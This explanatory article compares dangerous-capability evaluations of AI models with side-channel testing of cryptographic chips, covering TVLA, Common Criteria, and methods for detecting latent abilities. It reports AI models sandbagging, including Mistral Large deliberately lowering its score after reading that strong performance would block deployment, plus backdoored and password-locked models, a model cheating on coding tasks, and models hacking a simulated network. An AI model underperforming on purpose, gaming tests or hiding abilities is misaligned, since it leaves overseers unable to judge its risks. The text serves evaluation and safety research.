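# Detecting a capability versus demonstrating it in dangerous-capability evaluations

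## What capability tests and side-channel tests try to establish

AI developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to find out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the subject of these evaluations as what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes such "capabilities" from "propensities", which concern whether the model tends to behave as its makers intended, and rates current methods as unreliable for evaluating both.

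Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. If the model completes a dangerous task, the finding is fairly clear. Interpretation is harder when a model due for release has failed every dangerous task in the test suite, but other evidence suggests that it could do better, such as a pattern in its internal activity or wrong answers too regular to come from ignorance. The developer can treat that evidence as proof of the ability and hold the model back, or it can accept only a completed task as proof and release the model. OpenAI faced a related decision in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability in a coming model, though its evidence was strong test results rather than a suspicious failure.

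Laboratories that certify cryptographic chips have argued over a similar choice for more than a decade. A chip can leak information about its secret key through its power consumption. Some testers look for any statistical sign of a leak, and others try to extract the key. This dispute is useful for AI evaluation because statisticians have worked out how often the chip tests give the wrong result.

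### Thresholds, elicitation and latent capability

Developers compare the results of capability evaluations with the capability thresholds in their safety policies, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company traces the foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimal set of abilities the model would need. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it does economic damage on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's framework treats a model that reaches no threshold as an acceptable risk for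 release, so the accuracy of a negative finding matters a great deal.

That finding depends on how hard the testers tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it). A latent capability is one that a model has but does not show under ordinary testing, and elicitation means bringing it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's list of elicitation methods, which includes further training on the skill being tested, better prompts, tools, and several copies of a model working together.

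In a harmless example from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) further trained models on a single worked example of a test question. Some models that had no hidden behaviour and no reason to do badly then scored higher on the test. One example can hardly teach a subject, so the models presumably had much of the ability already and learned from the example how to use it.

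Even repeated sampling can fail to reveal latent knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual question-answering, compared the knowledge encoded inside language models with the knowledge expressed in their answers. In the extreme case, a model knew an answer perfectly by the internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts, so a tester who counted only correct answers would have concluded that the model did not know it.

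OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. The commentator AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the point of testing is to find an upper bound. Both are right, and the difficulty is that testers need an upper bound but a round of elicitation gives them only a lower one. Google also concedes that other people may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk.

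### Side channels and the two ways to test for them

A cryptographic chip, such as the one in a bank card, holds a secret key and uses it to encrypt or sign data. Even if the mathematics is sound and the key never appears in the output, a measurement of the chip's power use contains information about the data it processes, including secret data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that transistors consume power when they switch, and which of them switch depends partly on the data. Engineers call a physical by-product such as power use a side channel, and one recording of it during a cryptographic operation a trace.

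The effect can be small in a single trace but clear across many. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces from a smart card that was encrypting random inputs under one key. They knew the key, so they could calculate the value of a single bit that the card was handling at a chosen moment and sort the traces by that value. On the instrument's scale of 0 to 255, the readings at that moment averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Within each group the readings had a standard deviation of about 10, so a single trace is a poor guide to the bit, but with enough traces the two groups are easy to tell apart. An attacker who does not know the key can guess small pieces of it and check which guess fits the traces.

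A laboratory can look for leakage, meaning any measurable dependence of the traces on secret data, or it can try to recover the key. *Is your design leaking keys?* (Jun and Rohatgi, 2013), a conference talk, shows a case of each. In the successful attack, a smartphone's electromagnetic emissions displayed the sequence of arithmetic steps in a calculation, and the sequence revealed the secret key. In the other case, the emissions of a certified hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, differed between two keys, which is a leak but not yet an attack.

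*A Survey of Side-Channel Leakage Assessment* (2023) calls the two approaches to side-channel testing "attacking-style" and "leakage detection-style" assessment. The international certification scheme Common Criteria relies on attacks, which give concrete results but take time and need experts who keep up with a growing list of techniques. Detection is quicker and requires less of the tester. Its best-known version is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), a set of statistical tests from 2011. *Does My Device Leak Information?* (Mather, Oswald and colleagues, 2013) explains that a detection test shows whether any side-channel information is present, but not how much of it an attacker could exploit.

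### Errors, and what it takes to avoid them

In a leakage test, the tester assumes that there is no leak and checks whether the traces are too unusual to fit that assumption. A false positive is a report of a leak that does not exist, and a false negative is a missed leak. The tester fixes the accepted risk of a false positive in advance, and this is called the significance level. At a level of 5%, a single test will wrongly fail about 5 of every 100 chips that do not leak. Statistical power is the probability that the test finds a leak of a given size when it exists. With 95% power, the test will miss about 5 of every 100 chips that leak by that amount.

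The two risks pull against each other. For a fixed number of traces, a tester who demands stronger evidence before reporting a leak will miss more real ones. Collecting more traces reduces both risks, and Whitnall and Oswald (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, a study of the international standard built on TVLA, give the formula for how many:

N = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

N is the total number of traces, and d is the size of the leak, measured as the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The constants z₁ and z₂ come from the two error rates. When both rates are 5%, they are 1.96 and 1.645, and the formula simplifies to about 52 / d².

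For the smart card above, d is roughly 0.49, and about 220 traces would be enough to detect the leak. Whitnall and Oswald also measured three real devices and found that leaks with a d of about 0.04 were enough for a successful attack. Detecting a leak that small takes 32,487 traces. The required number grows with the inverse square of the leak's size, so a leak ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many traces.

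A test's power depends on the size of the leak, and a test that is excellent at one size can be nearly useless at another. Whitnall and Oswald estimate that a test with 10,000 traces and a 5% significance level has about 7% power to detect a leak of size 0.01, so a chip with such a leak would pass about 93% of the time.

### Certifying vulnerability and certifying security

Whitnall and Oswald distinguish two goals that an outside evaluator may have. Certifying vulnerability means finding a leak in at least one place in the traces. Because one leak is enough to fail the device, the evaluator has to guard against false positives. Certifying security means testing thoroughly and finding no leak, so the main risk is a false negative. This second goal is harder because a statistical test can give evidence of a leak but cannot prove that none exists. A clean result is evidence of security only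 if the test had enough power to detect leaks of the size that matters and the evaluator looked everywhere they might be.

For AI, the corresponding claims are that the model has the capability and that the model lacks it. A single completed task can establish the first, if the task was a fair test and the model did not cheat, but no single failure can establish the second. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a mathematical argument for part of this claim. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes, and more, can answer exactly as a weaker model would, so behavioural tests alone cannot tell the two apart. On this argument, anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model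 lacks a capability is assuming that the model cooperated.

The choice of method cuts across the choice of claim, which gives four possible results:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** (look for a signal) | The chip leaks, or the model has some form of the ability. Whether anyone could use it is open. | No signal of the kind and size that the test could find. |
| **Demonstration** (attack the chip, or set the model the task) | The tester has the key, or the model has done the task. | This tester, with these methods and this much time, did not succeed. |

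If a model fails every dangerous task but a side-channel test suggests it has the capability, the results fall in the top left and bottom right cells of the table. The two results are compatible, and neither settles whether the model has the capability.

### Two meanings of "detection" in AI work

AI researchers use "detection" for two different inferences. The first is that a model has a capability it has not demonstrated, based on some other signal. The second is that a model is performing below its true ability, which is usually called sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues use "detection" only for the second and distinguish it from elicitation, which aims to recover a model's full performance whatever the cause of the underperformance. In their experiments, training on one worked example restored the full performance of every model they had built to sandbag. But it sometimes improved models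 that were not sandbagging too, so a jump in score did not reliably identify the sandbaggers.

Google uses "detect" even more loosely, to mean noticing by any means, including ordinary task-based tests, that a model has reached a threshold. It is clearer to keep "detection" for inferring a capability from a signal, and to use "sandbagging detection" for testing whether the model is holding back.

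An experiment on small models shows that a test can detect a capability even when the model does not demonstrate it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a technique that psychologists use to catch patients who feign impairment. Someone who cannot answer a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance, while someone who scores far below chance probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. On economics questions with ten options, where guessing gives 10%, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.6% when answering normally and 2.4% when told to choose the option least likely to be correct. A score that low is hard to explain unless the model could identify many of the right answers, so the failure is itself a sign of the capability.

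Cacioli gave three models a vaguer instruction, to underperform deliberately as if they were much weaker, and tested each in four subjects. None of the twelve scores fell below chance. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, but it did so by answering E or F about 58% of the time, regardless of which option was correct. Cacioli proposes such shifts in position as a better sign of sandbagging at this scale. They may well be, but an evaluator who noticed the preference for E and F would detect the underperformance without learning how many questions the model could have answered correctly.

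The reverse also happens. The innocent models whose scores rose after one worked example had a latent capability and were not sandbagging at all.

### How far the comparison goes

The comparison between AI evaluation and side-channel certification is this reference's own. A limited search found no publication that makes it, though one may exist. The closest work found is *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), which covers language models that disclose private data, not dangerous capabilities. It examines what would turn an audit that found no leak into a certificate, and it treats finding one leak, estimating the share of records that leak, and guaranteeing a limit for every permitted prompt as separate questions. Chip testing involves the same division.

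Differences between the two fields limit what one can borrow from the other. Experiments have shown language models doing worse in evaluations than elsewhere, whereas being in a laboratory does not normally make a chip leak less. In the smart-card experiment, the researchers also knew the key, so they could sort the traces by the true value of the secret and see whether the readings followed it. AI evaluators have no list of a new model's true abilities to check a signal against. Researchers work around this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, but so far they have used only small numbers of them. Taylor and colleagues had ten, which they said was too few to estimate error rates for the methods they tried.

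## The view that a detected signal is enough

In 2011, Goodwill, Jun and colleagues at Cryptography Research proposed that a laboratory should be able to fail a chip without breaking it. They wrote in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* that "we do not require full key extraction to fail a device". A chip fails if the tester can show that secret data has a statistically significant effect on the traces. The researchers presented the proposal at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, and it became the framework that engineers now call TVLA.

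### The case for testing without an attack

Their argument starts from the practical problems of certifying by attack, above all the growing list of techniques that a laboratory has to keep up with. Whitnall and Oswald criticise how a later standard applied TVLA, but they too call the attack-based approach of Common Criteria and EMVCo (the payment-card industry's scheme) unsustainable, partly because testers cannot easily tell in advance which attacks matter for a given chip.

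Goodwill and colleagues wanted a test that gives the same result in different laboratories, takes no more than about six hours and does not need an exceptionally skilled operator. They conceded that no standard test can guarantee resistance to every attack, and aimed instead to check that the manufacturer had taken enough care over the chip's countermeasures. The detailed procedure they published is for chips that need a moderate level of security.

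The most persuasive argument for this view is that no attack on the traces can succeed if they contain no information about the secret, and this includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. A tester who looks for the information itself can therefore cover many attacks at once. But a leak may be too small or too awkward to exploit, and Goodwill and colleagues say only that a leak "could potentially create vulnerabilities". Their rule will therefore fail some chips that nobody could have attacked. This mainly hurts the manufacturer, whereas passing a vulnerable chip hurts the people who rely on it.

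Almost any chip will show some difference if the tester collects enough traces, so Goodwill and colleagues have the tester collect only about as many as an attacker could reasonably record. If the chip limits how often it will use one key, the tester keeps to the same limit. A significant result then means that an attacker with a similar amount of data would also have evidence of the leak.

The design also separates the statistics from the list of known attacks. If a new attack exploits a kind of leak that the test misses, the people who write the test requirements can change the inputs or how the traces are sorted, and the operator still runs the same calculation.

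### How TVLA works

Goodwill and colleagues set out the full procedure for AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in ten or more rounds. The tester loads a published key and records the chip's power use while it repeatedly encrypts one fixed input, and while it encrypts inputs that vary as if at random under the same key. The researchers recommend alternating between the two kinds of input, because a gradual change in temperature could otherwise create a difference unrelated to the data. If the chip hides its data well, its average power use should be the same for both.

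The tester divides the traces into two separate batches, each containing fixed-input and random-input traces, and begins with the first. At every moment of the recording, the tester compares the two kinds of trace using Welch's t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average readings of the two groups at that moment, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. The top of the fraction is the gap between the averages, and the bottom is the standard error, roughly the gap to expect from chance alone. Welch's version of the statistic does not require the groups to be equally large or equally variable.

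For the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured, the two averages were 5 units apart and the readings had a standard deviation of about 10. With 50 traces in each group, t would be about 2.5, which could be luck. With 2,000, it would be about 16. The leak is the same size in both cases, but the larger sample gives much stronger evidence for it.

TVLA sets the threshold at 4.5 in either direction. For large numbers of traces, a chip with no leak would exceed it at any given moment about once in 100,000 tests. But a single evaluation includes many comparisons. After the fixed-versus-random test, the tester can run up to 896 more on the random-input traces, each time sorting them by the value of one bit or byte inside the encryption. If every trace contained 5,000 readings, the full evaluation would include about 4.5 million comparisons, and a chip with no leak would exceed the threshold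 about 45 times by chance.

For this reason the tester repeats every test on fresh data. The chip fails only if t exceeds the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction in both batches, but one such match in any test is enough. A real leak should reappear in the same place, whereas chance results rarely coincide. In the example above, the repeat reduces the expected number of false alarms from 45 to about 0.0002.

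In the fixed-versus-random test, the tester looks only at the middle third of the encryption. This is probably because at the beginning and end the chip handles its input and output, which are not secret and differ between the two groups anyway.

Goodwill and colleagues tried the procedure on three AES devices. A smart card without countermeasures failed after four minutes of data collection, with a t-value of 74.9 in the fixed-versus-random test. An unprotected design on a programmable chip failed after 50 minutes, with a t-value of 190. The third device used masking, a countermeasure that mixes random numbers into the computation. It passed every test the researchers ran, with a highest t-value of 3.94 after three hours and 216,000 traces.

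The protected device's pass is weaker evidence than it first appears. The device did not allow repeated encryption of the same input, so the researchers had to leave out the fixed-versus-random test, which was the most sensitive. On the unprotected programmable chip, that test gave a value of 190, while no other test gave a value above 5.54 and two of the five remaining categories detected no leakage. The protected device therefore faced only tests that a heavily leaking chip had failed narrowly or not at all.

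### Adoption as an international standard

In 2016 a version of TVLA became part of ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing cryptographic modules against side-channel attacks. For symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, the standard made TVLA the only required test against differential attacks, which compare many traces statistically. Whitnall and Oswald describe the standard as the first side-channel assessment regime to rely on TVLA alone.

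They also point out that ISO's standard was the only publicly available one of its kind in 2019. A manufacturer can read it to see what its chip has to pass, whereas the attack-based schemes do not publish the list of attacks their laboratories consider. The standard applies to modules seeking security level 3 or 4 under a companion standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which Whitnall and Oswald describe as the intended replacement for the main US scheme.

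ISO did not adopt the 2011 proposal unchanged. Whitnall and Oswald set out the differences:

| | Proposal of 2011 | ISO 2016, level 3 | ISO 2016, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Significance level of each test** | About 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Traces** | At least 5,000, and as many as an attacker could reasonably collect | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Time for collecting traces** | At least 3 hours | At most 6 hours per test | At most 24 hours per test |
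| **Fixed input** | Specified in advance | Chosen by the tester | Chosen by the tester |

The most striking change is in the significance level. For large samples, a level of 0.05 corresponds to a t-value of about 1.96, which makes false positives much more likely than a threshold of 4.5 does. The protected device in the 2011 trials reached 3.94, well above 1.96, although it would have failed only if the t-value had exceeded the limit at the same moment in both batches.

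Fixing the number of traces also makes the test less representative of a real attack. In the original proposal, the number depended on how many traces an attacker could collect from the particular chip. Whitnall and Oswald think ISO took its limits on traces and time from the older US scheme, which was originally based on attacks. They also found the standard unclear about whether the 10,000 or 100,000 traces cover the fixed and random inputs together or each separately.

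The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* replaced the 2016 standard in January 2024. Its foreword lists three main changes: test methods updated in line with research, numbered requirements, and a new introduction on the level of security to expect. The introduction describes the assurance as "low to medium" and says that a high level is out of reach because the tester examines the module only from outside. It adds that attackers with more resources may still succeed against a module that has passed, and that the tests cover leakage only during cryptographic operations that use keys, so they would miss emissions from a key in transit between parts of the module.

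Despite these warnings, the new edition keeps the original case for detection. It still describes its tests as an efficient "push-button" approach, meaning that they are technically sound, repeatable and moderate in cost. The contents list of ISO/IEC's 2023 final draft shows separate time limits and pass/fail conditions for levels 3 and 4. The figures are in an annex that the free preview leaves out, so the public text does not show whether the revision kept the 5% significance level.

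### Noise injection in AI models

Much of Goodwill and colleagues' reasoning applies to AI evaluation. No tester can try every prompt, tool and training method that might bring out a dangerous ability, and people will keep finding better ones after the model's release. A reliable signal would also spare testers from making a model produce dangerous material to prove that it can. Two published methods come close to providing such a signal, although both were designed to detect concealed behaviour rather than to certify an ability.

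The older method adds random noise to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Noise normally makes a model worse. But Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that it should raise a sandbagging model's score if it disrupts whatever is holding the model back before it damages the underlying ability.

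The measure was an improvement ratio, the model's best score under noise divided by its score without noise. Each test used five random patterns of noise at many strengths. Because the ratio takes the best result from hundreds of attempts, even an honest model can score slightly above 1 by luck.

The experiments covered eight models from 2023 and 2024, the largest of which, Mistral Large, had about 120 billion weights. The questions came from standard tests of school science, mathematics, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge. In most of the experiments the researchers told the model to answer badly. They also used password-locked models, which perform poorly unless the prompt contains a particular password. The ratios for models answering normally ranged from 1.00 to 1.14, and those for sandbagging models ranged from 1.18 to 10.29. A simple classifier that used only the ratio told the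 two apart with 96.2% accuracy on models it had not seen.

A very high ratio does not by itself show how much of a model's ability the noise recovered. Since no score can exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.29 means that the model scored below 10% before the researchers added noise. On a test with four options, random guessing gives 25%, so if noise made such a model stop avoiding the right answers and simply guess, its score would more than double. The low starting score is already a sign of ability, as in Cacioli's experiment.

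The result for Mistral Large is more informative. The researchers told it to do its best on mathematics problems, but during the task it found a note saying that its developer would not deploy a model that did too well. Its score fell to 66.6% on a set of 30 problems, while two of the noisy versions solved all 30. Those correct answers demonstrated the ability directly, so the method went beyond detection in this case. Tice and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that only detect sandbagging. However, the evidence comes from one small set of school-level problems, and the model's written reasoning had already shown that it was giving wrong answers on purpose.

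A later test by Taylor and colleagues was less encouraging. They applied a version of the method to two models with 70 billion weights that they had trained to sandbag. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but there was usually some improvement in both cases. They concluded that the method was unreliable and could not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation. They had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were simply told to sandbag. One of the two trained models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, a subtler way to fail than choosing wrong answers on instruction.

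A real average difference may still be of little use for judging a single model. Given the spreads that Taylor and colleagues report, the two averages are a little under 0.6 standard deviations apart. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a task on which a model is sandbagging would have the higher ratio in only about two of every three comparisons with a task on which it is not. The smart card's leak was of a similar size, but Kocher and colleagues could average thousands of traces from one card. An evaluator can rerun the same task with new noise to get a more precise ratio for that task, but this does not remove the natural variation between tasks, and the reruns take a lot of compute when each task is long.

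Noise injection can therefore reveal an ability when the noisy model gives correct answers that guessing cannot explain. A raised ratio without such answers is only a hint, and it does not distinguish a model that is withholding an ability from one that nobody has prompted well. More targeted interventions may do better. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) restored withheld ability on harmless science questions in 28 of 33 runs by editing the internal activity of small models.

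### Activation-matched finetuning

The newer method does not require the model to answer anything. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) starts from a problem much like the one in chip testing. An auditor who receives a finished model may have to certify it without knowing what hidden behaviour to look for or what triggers it, and cannot try every possible trigger.

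Their method compares the suspect model with a public model that the auditor assumes to be clean. The auditor trains the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The clean model learns to copy the suspect model's normal processing but not a hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts rarely trigger it. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures the gap between their activations on each one. A large gap means the suspect model is doing something its ordinary behaviour did not predict.

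The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular kind of input. Two were Chinese models examined for political censorship, one cheated on coding tasks, and one sandbagged. Every suspect received the same 518 groups of prompts, and the method ranked the groups by the size of the gap. The researchers scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on the main measure, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. The signal for censorship was weaker, and one Chinese model scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking.

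The sandbagging model, a password-locked version of Gemma-2, answers multiple-choice questions little better than at random without the password. The ranking score for this model was 0.87, against 0.17 for chance. The gap on multiple-choice prompts was 12.7 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, so an auditor would have good reason to investigate how the model handled such questions. The researchers obtained this result without reading any of the model's answers.

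But the signal does not show what the model can do. The gap was even larger, at 26.3 standard deviations, on prompts that contained the password, where the model answers competently, so its size evidently does not measure how much ability the model is withholding. The gap shows that special training has changed how the model processes these prompts, and training that had damaged the model's ability might well produce a similar gap. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with the model that cheated on coding tasks. Nearly all of its extra training concerned graded tasks, so they could not fully separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the general effect of training on such tasks.

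Leakage is a good reason to fail a chip because every side-channel attack depends on it, but a dangerous ability does not depend on a hidden trigger. A model may have the ability because it learned a lot of biology or programming, and testers may miss it because they used poor prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude behaviour that has no narrow trigger from the scope of their method. Similarly, if a model is not suppressing an ability, noise has no suppression to disrupt. Even if either method worked perfectly for its purpose, a clean result would not rule out an ordinary latent capability.

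Neither group offers a pass/fail rule like the one in TVLA. Tice and colleagues advise testers to look for "dramatic outliers" and recommend noise injection as one of several defences. They also built a version for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, so that other testers can use it. Activation-matched finetuning gives a human auditor a ranked list of prompts to investigate, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn auditors not to treat their signal as "a safety certificate". Neither paper identifies a public standard that certifies models on such signals, though one may exist. A developer may still choose to tighten its safeguards on incomplete evidence.

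## The view that only a demonstration counts

A laboratory that extracts a chip's secret key can prove the key is right by decrypting a message with it. It does not need a significance level, because the chance of guessing a 128-bit key is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. If a chip fails a leakage test, the manufacturer can still argue that the t-value crossed the threshold by chance, or that the leak is real but useless to an attacker. Those who accept only a demonstration think the tester should settle such arguments by carrying out the attack.

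An attack also shows how serious the problem is. The t-values from the 2011 TVLA trials do not show which of the two unprotected devices is easier to break. Someone who has broken both can compare the time, equipment and skill each attack took. Other laboratories can repeat an attack, and the manufacturer can check whether a fix stops it.

### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Common Criteria has turned this comparison into a scoring system, which Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*. The manufacturer of a smart card states what the card protects and how strong an attacker it can resist. An accredited laboratory then tests those claims by attacking the card, and a government agency oversees the process. The resistance scale runs from 1 (basic attackers) to 5 (attackers with "high attack potential"). The scheme's better-known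 Evaluation Assurance Levels, from 1 to 7, describe how rigorously the laboratory checked the claims, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a more secure card.

When an attack works, the laboratory scores the effort it took on six factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to the device, equipment, and the use of open samples (roughly, copies of the chip on which testers can run their own software). It scores these factors once for "identification", finding the weakness and working out the attack for the first time, and again for "exploitation", using those findings in an attack. The total is the attack's rating. A high rating means the attack was difficult, so a successful attack counts against a card when its rating is low. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) applies the same method in the European Union's certification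 scheme.

The general Common Criteria rules do not separate the two phases, but the smart-card industry does because they can require very different amounts of effort. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the official rating document, describes exploitation as the effort an attack takes "once a script is published on the Internet". An expert might need months to find a weakness that a novice with the script could use in an afternoon. Adding the two scores partly hides this difference, because an attack that was very hard to find can still have a high total after it becomes easy to repeat. Anyone who relies on the certificate would want to know both scores.

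An industry group of certification bodies, laboratories and manufacturers maintains the confidential list of attacks that laboratories must consider. The list is secret because it would be useful to criminals, but the secrecy weakens the claim that others can check a demonstration. Other experts can check a successful attack by repeating it, but if a card passes, its users cannot see which attacks the laboratory tried and have to trust the laboratory and the agency that oversees it.

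Azouaoui and colleagues nevertheless think that Common Criteria is much more demanding than the ISO standard based on TVLA, because it requires the laboratory to imitate the best practical attacker. They add that what counts as "practical" is partly a matter of opinion and changes over time.

### Completed tasks as evidence about AI models

The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is a suite of tasks with an unmistakable end point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, hides a "flag", which is a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system and asks the model to find it. The flag serves the same purpose as the chip's key because a model is very unlikely to guess it.

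In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without human help. In each task, which is self-contained, the model has to find and exploit a weakness. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates across the tasks to estimate the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

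That figure depends on a per-task limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the limit fixed to compare old and new models, and acknowledges that this understates what the best ones can do.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the task length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. The calculation used few models, but leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

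Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, but the suite was too easy to measure by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

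AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. The designers of its earlier ranges deliberately left a weak route for the model to find, but the newest range has no such route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from December. Both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking.

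Like a Common Criteria rating, these results include the effort required. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Smart-card testers would class this time and money as identification effort, because the models had to discover a way in. Repeating an attack that a model has already worked out would probably take much less time and money.

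A configuration error in AISI's demonstration let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking in from outside, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The network also had automated defences but no security staff. Zero Energy therefore shows that the models can take over a well-secured network from a partial foothold when no security staff respond. It does not establish how much harm this would allow on a live network.

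### What a failure leaves open

A completed task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the model can't do the task, partly because results vary by chance. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail 12 times in a row about 28% of the time. An attacker who makes 22 attempts with the same model has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Another is the budget. GPT-5.5 needed more than 2.5 million tokens to solve the sixth long task reliably, so a tester who stopped at that limit would have underestimated the model. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve with more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.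 It describes even the successful models' results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The tools around the model can matter more than either. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives an example from 2024. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating the first result as a limit would have understated the model's capability by a factor of 14 or more. A developer can also improve a model without changing its name. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete both of the institute's ranges, but a later version did, solving one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

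Success is also limited evidence, because it shows only that a model can do tasks like the one it completed. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, without planted flaws, and sorts its challenges by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Difficulty for people is evidently an imperfect guide to difficulty for models, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model will fail everything above the level where it first struggles. The failures in the Elite class do not establish an upper limit on the model's capability either, for the reasons above.

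A developer who took this to mean that failure is no evidence at all could never clear a model for release.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse by people, the developer only needs to know what an attacker could get the model to do. If the evaluators are better at bringing out a dangerous capability than any likely attacker, their failure to do so is reassuring. They might have that advantage if they can use versions of the model without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous skill, and attackers cannot. But Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this standard, and the advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. The evaluators' failure would also be weak evidence of safety for a model that acts on its own, since the model might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out.

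### Successes that prove less than they seem to

A completed task can be a false positive. If the solution to a hacking exercise is on the internet, a model may have read it during training and can then repeat it without being able to solve a similar new exercise. Testers therefore have good reason to keep their tasks private, even though this makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' success on Zero Energy. They solved it the first time AISI used it, and there was no official solution to leak because nobody had planted a route.

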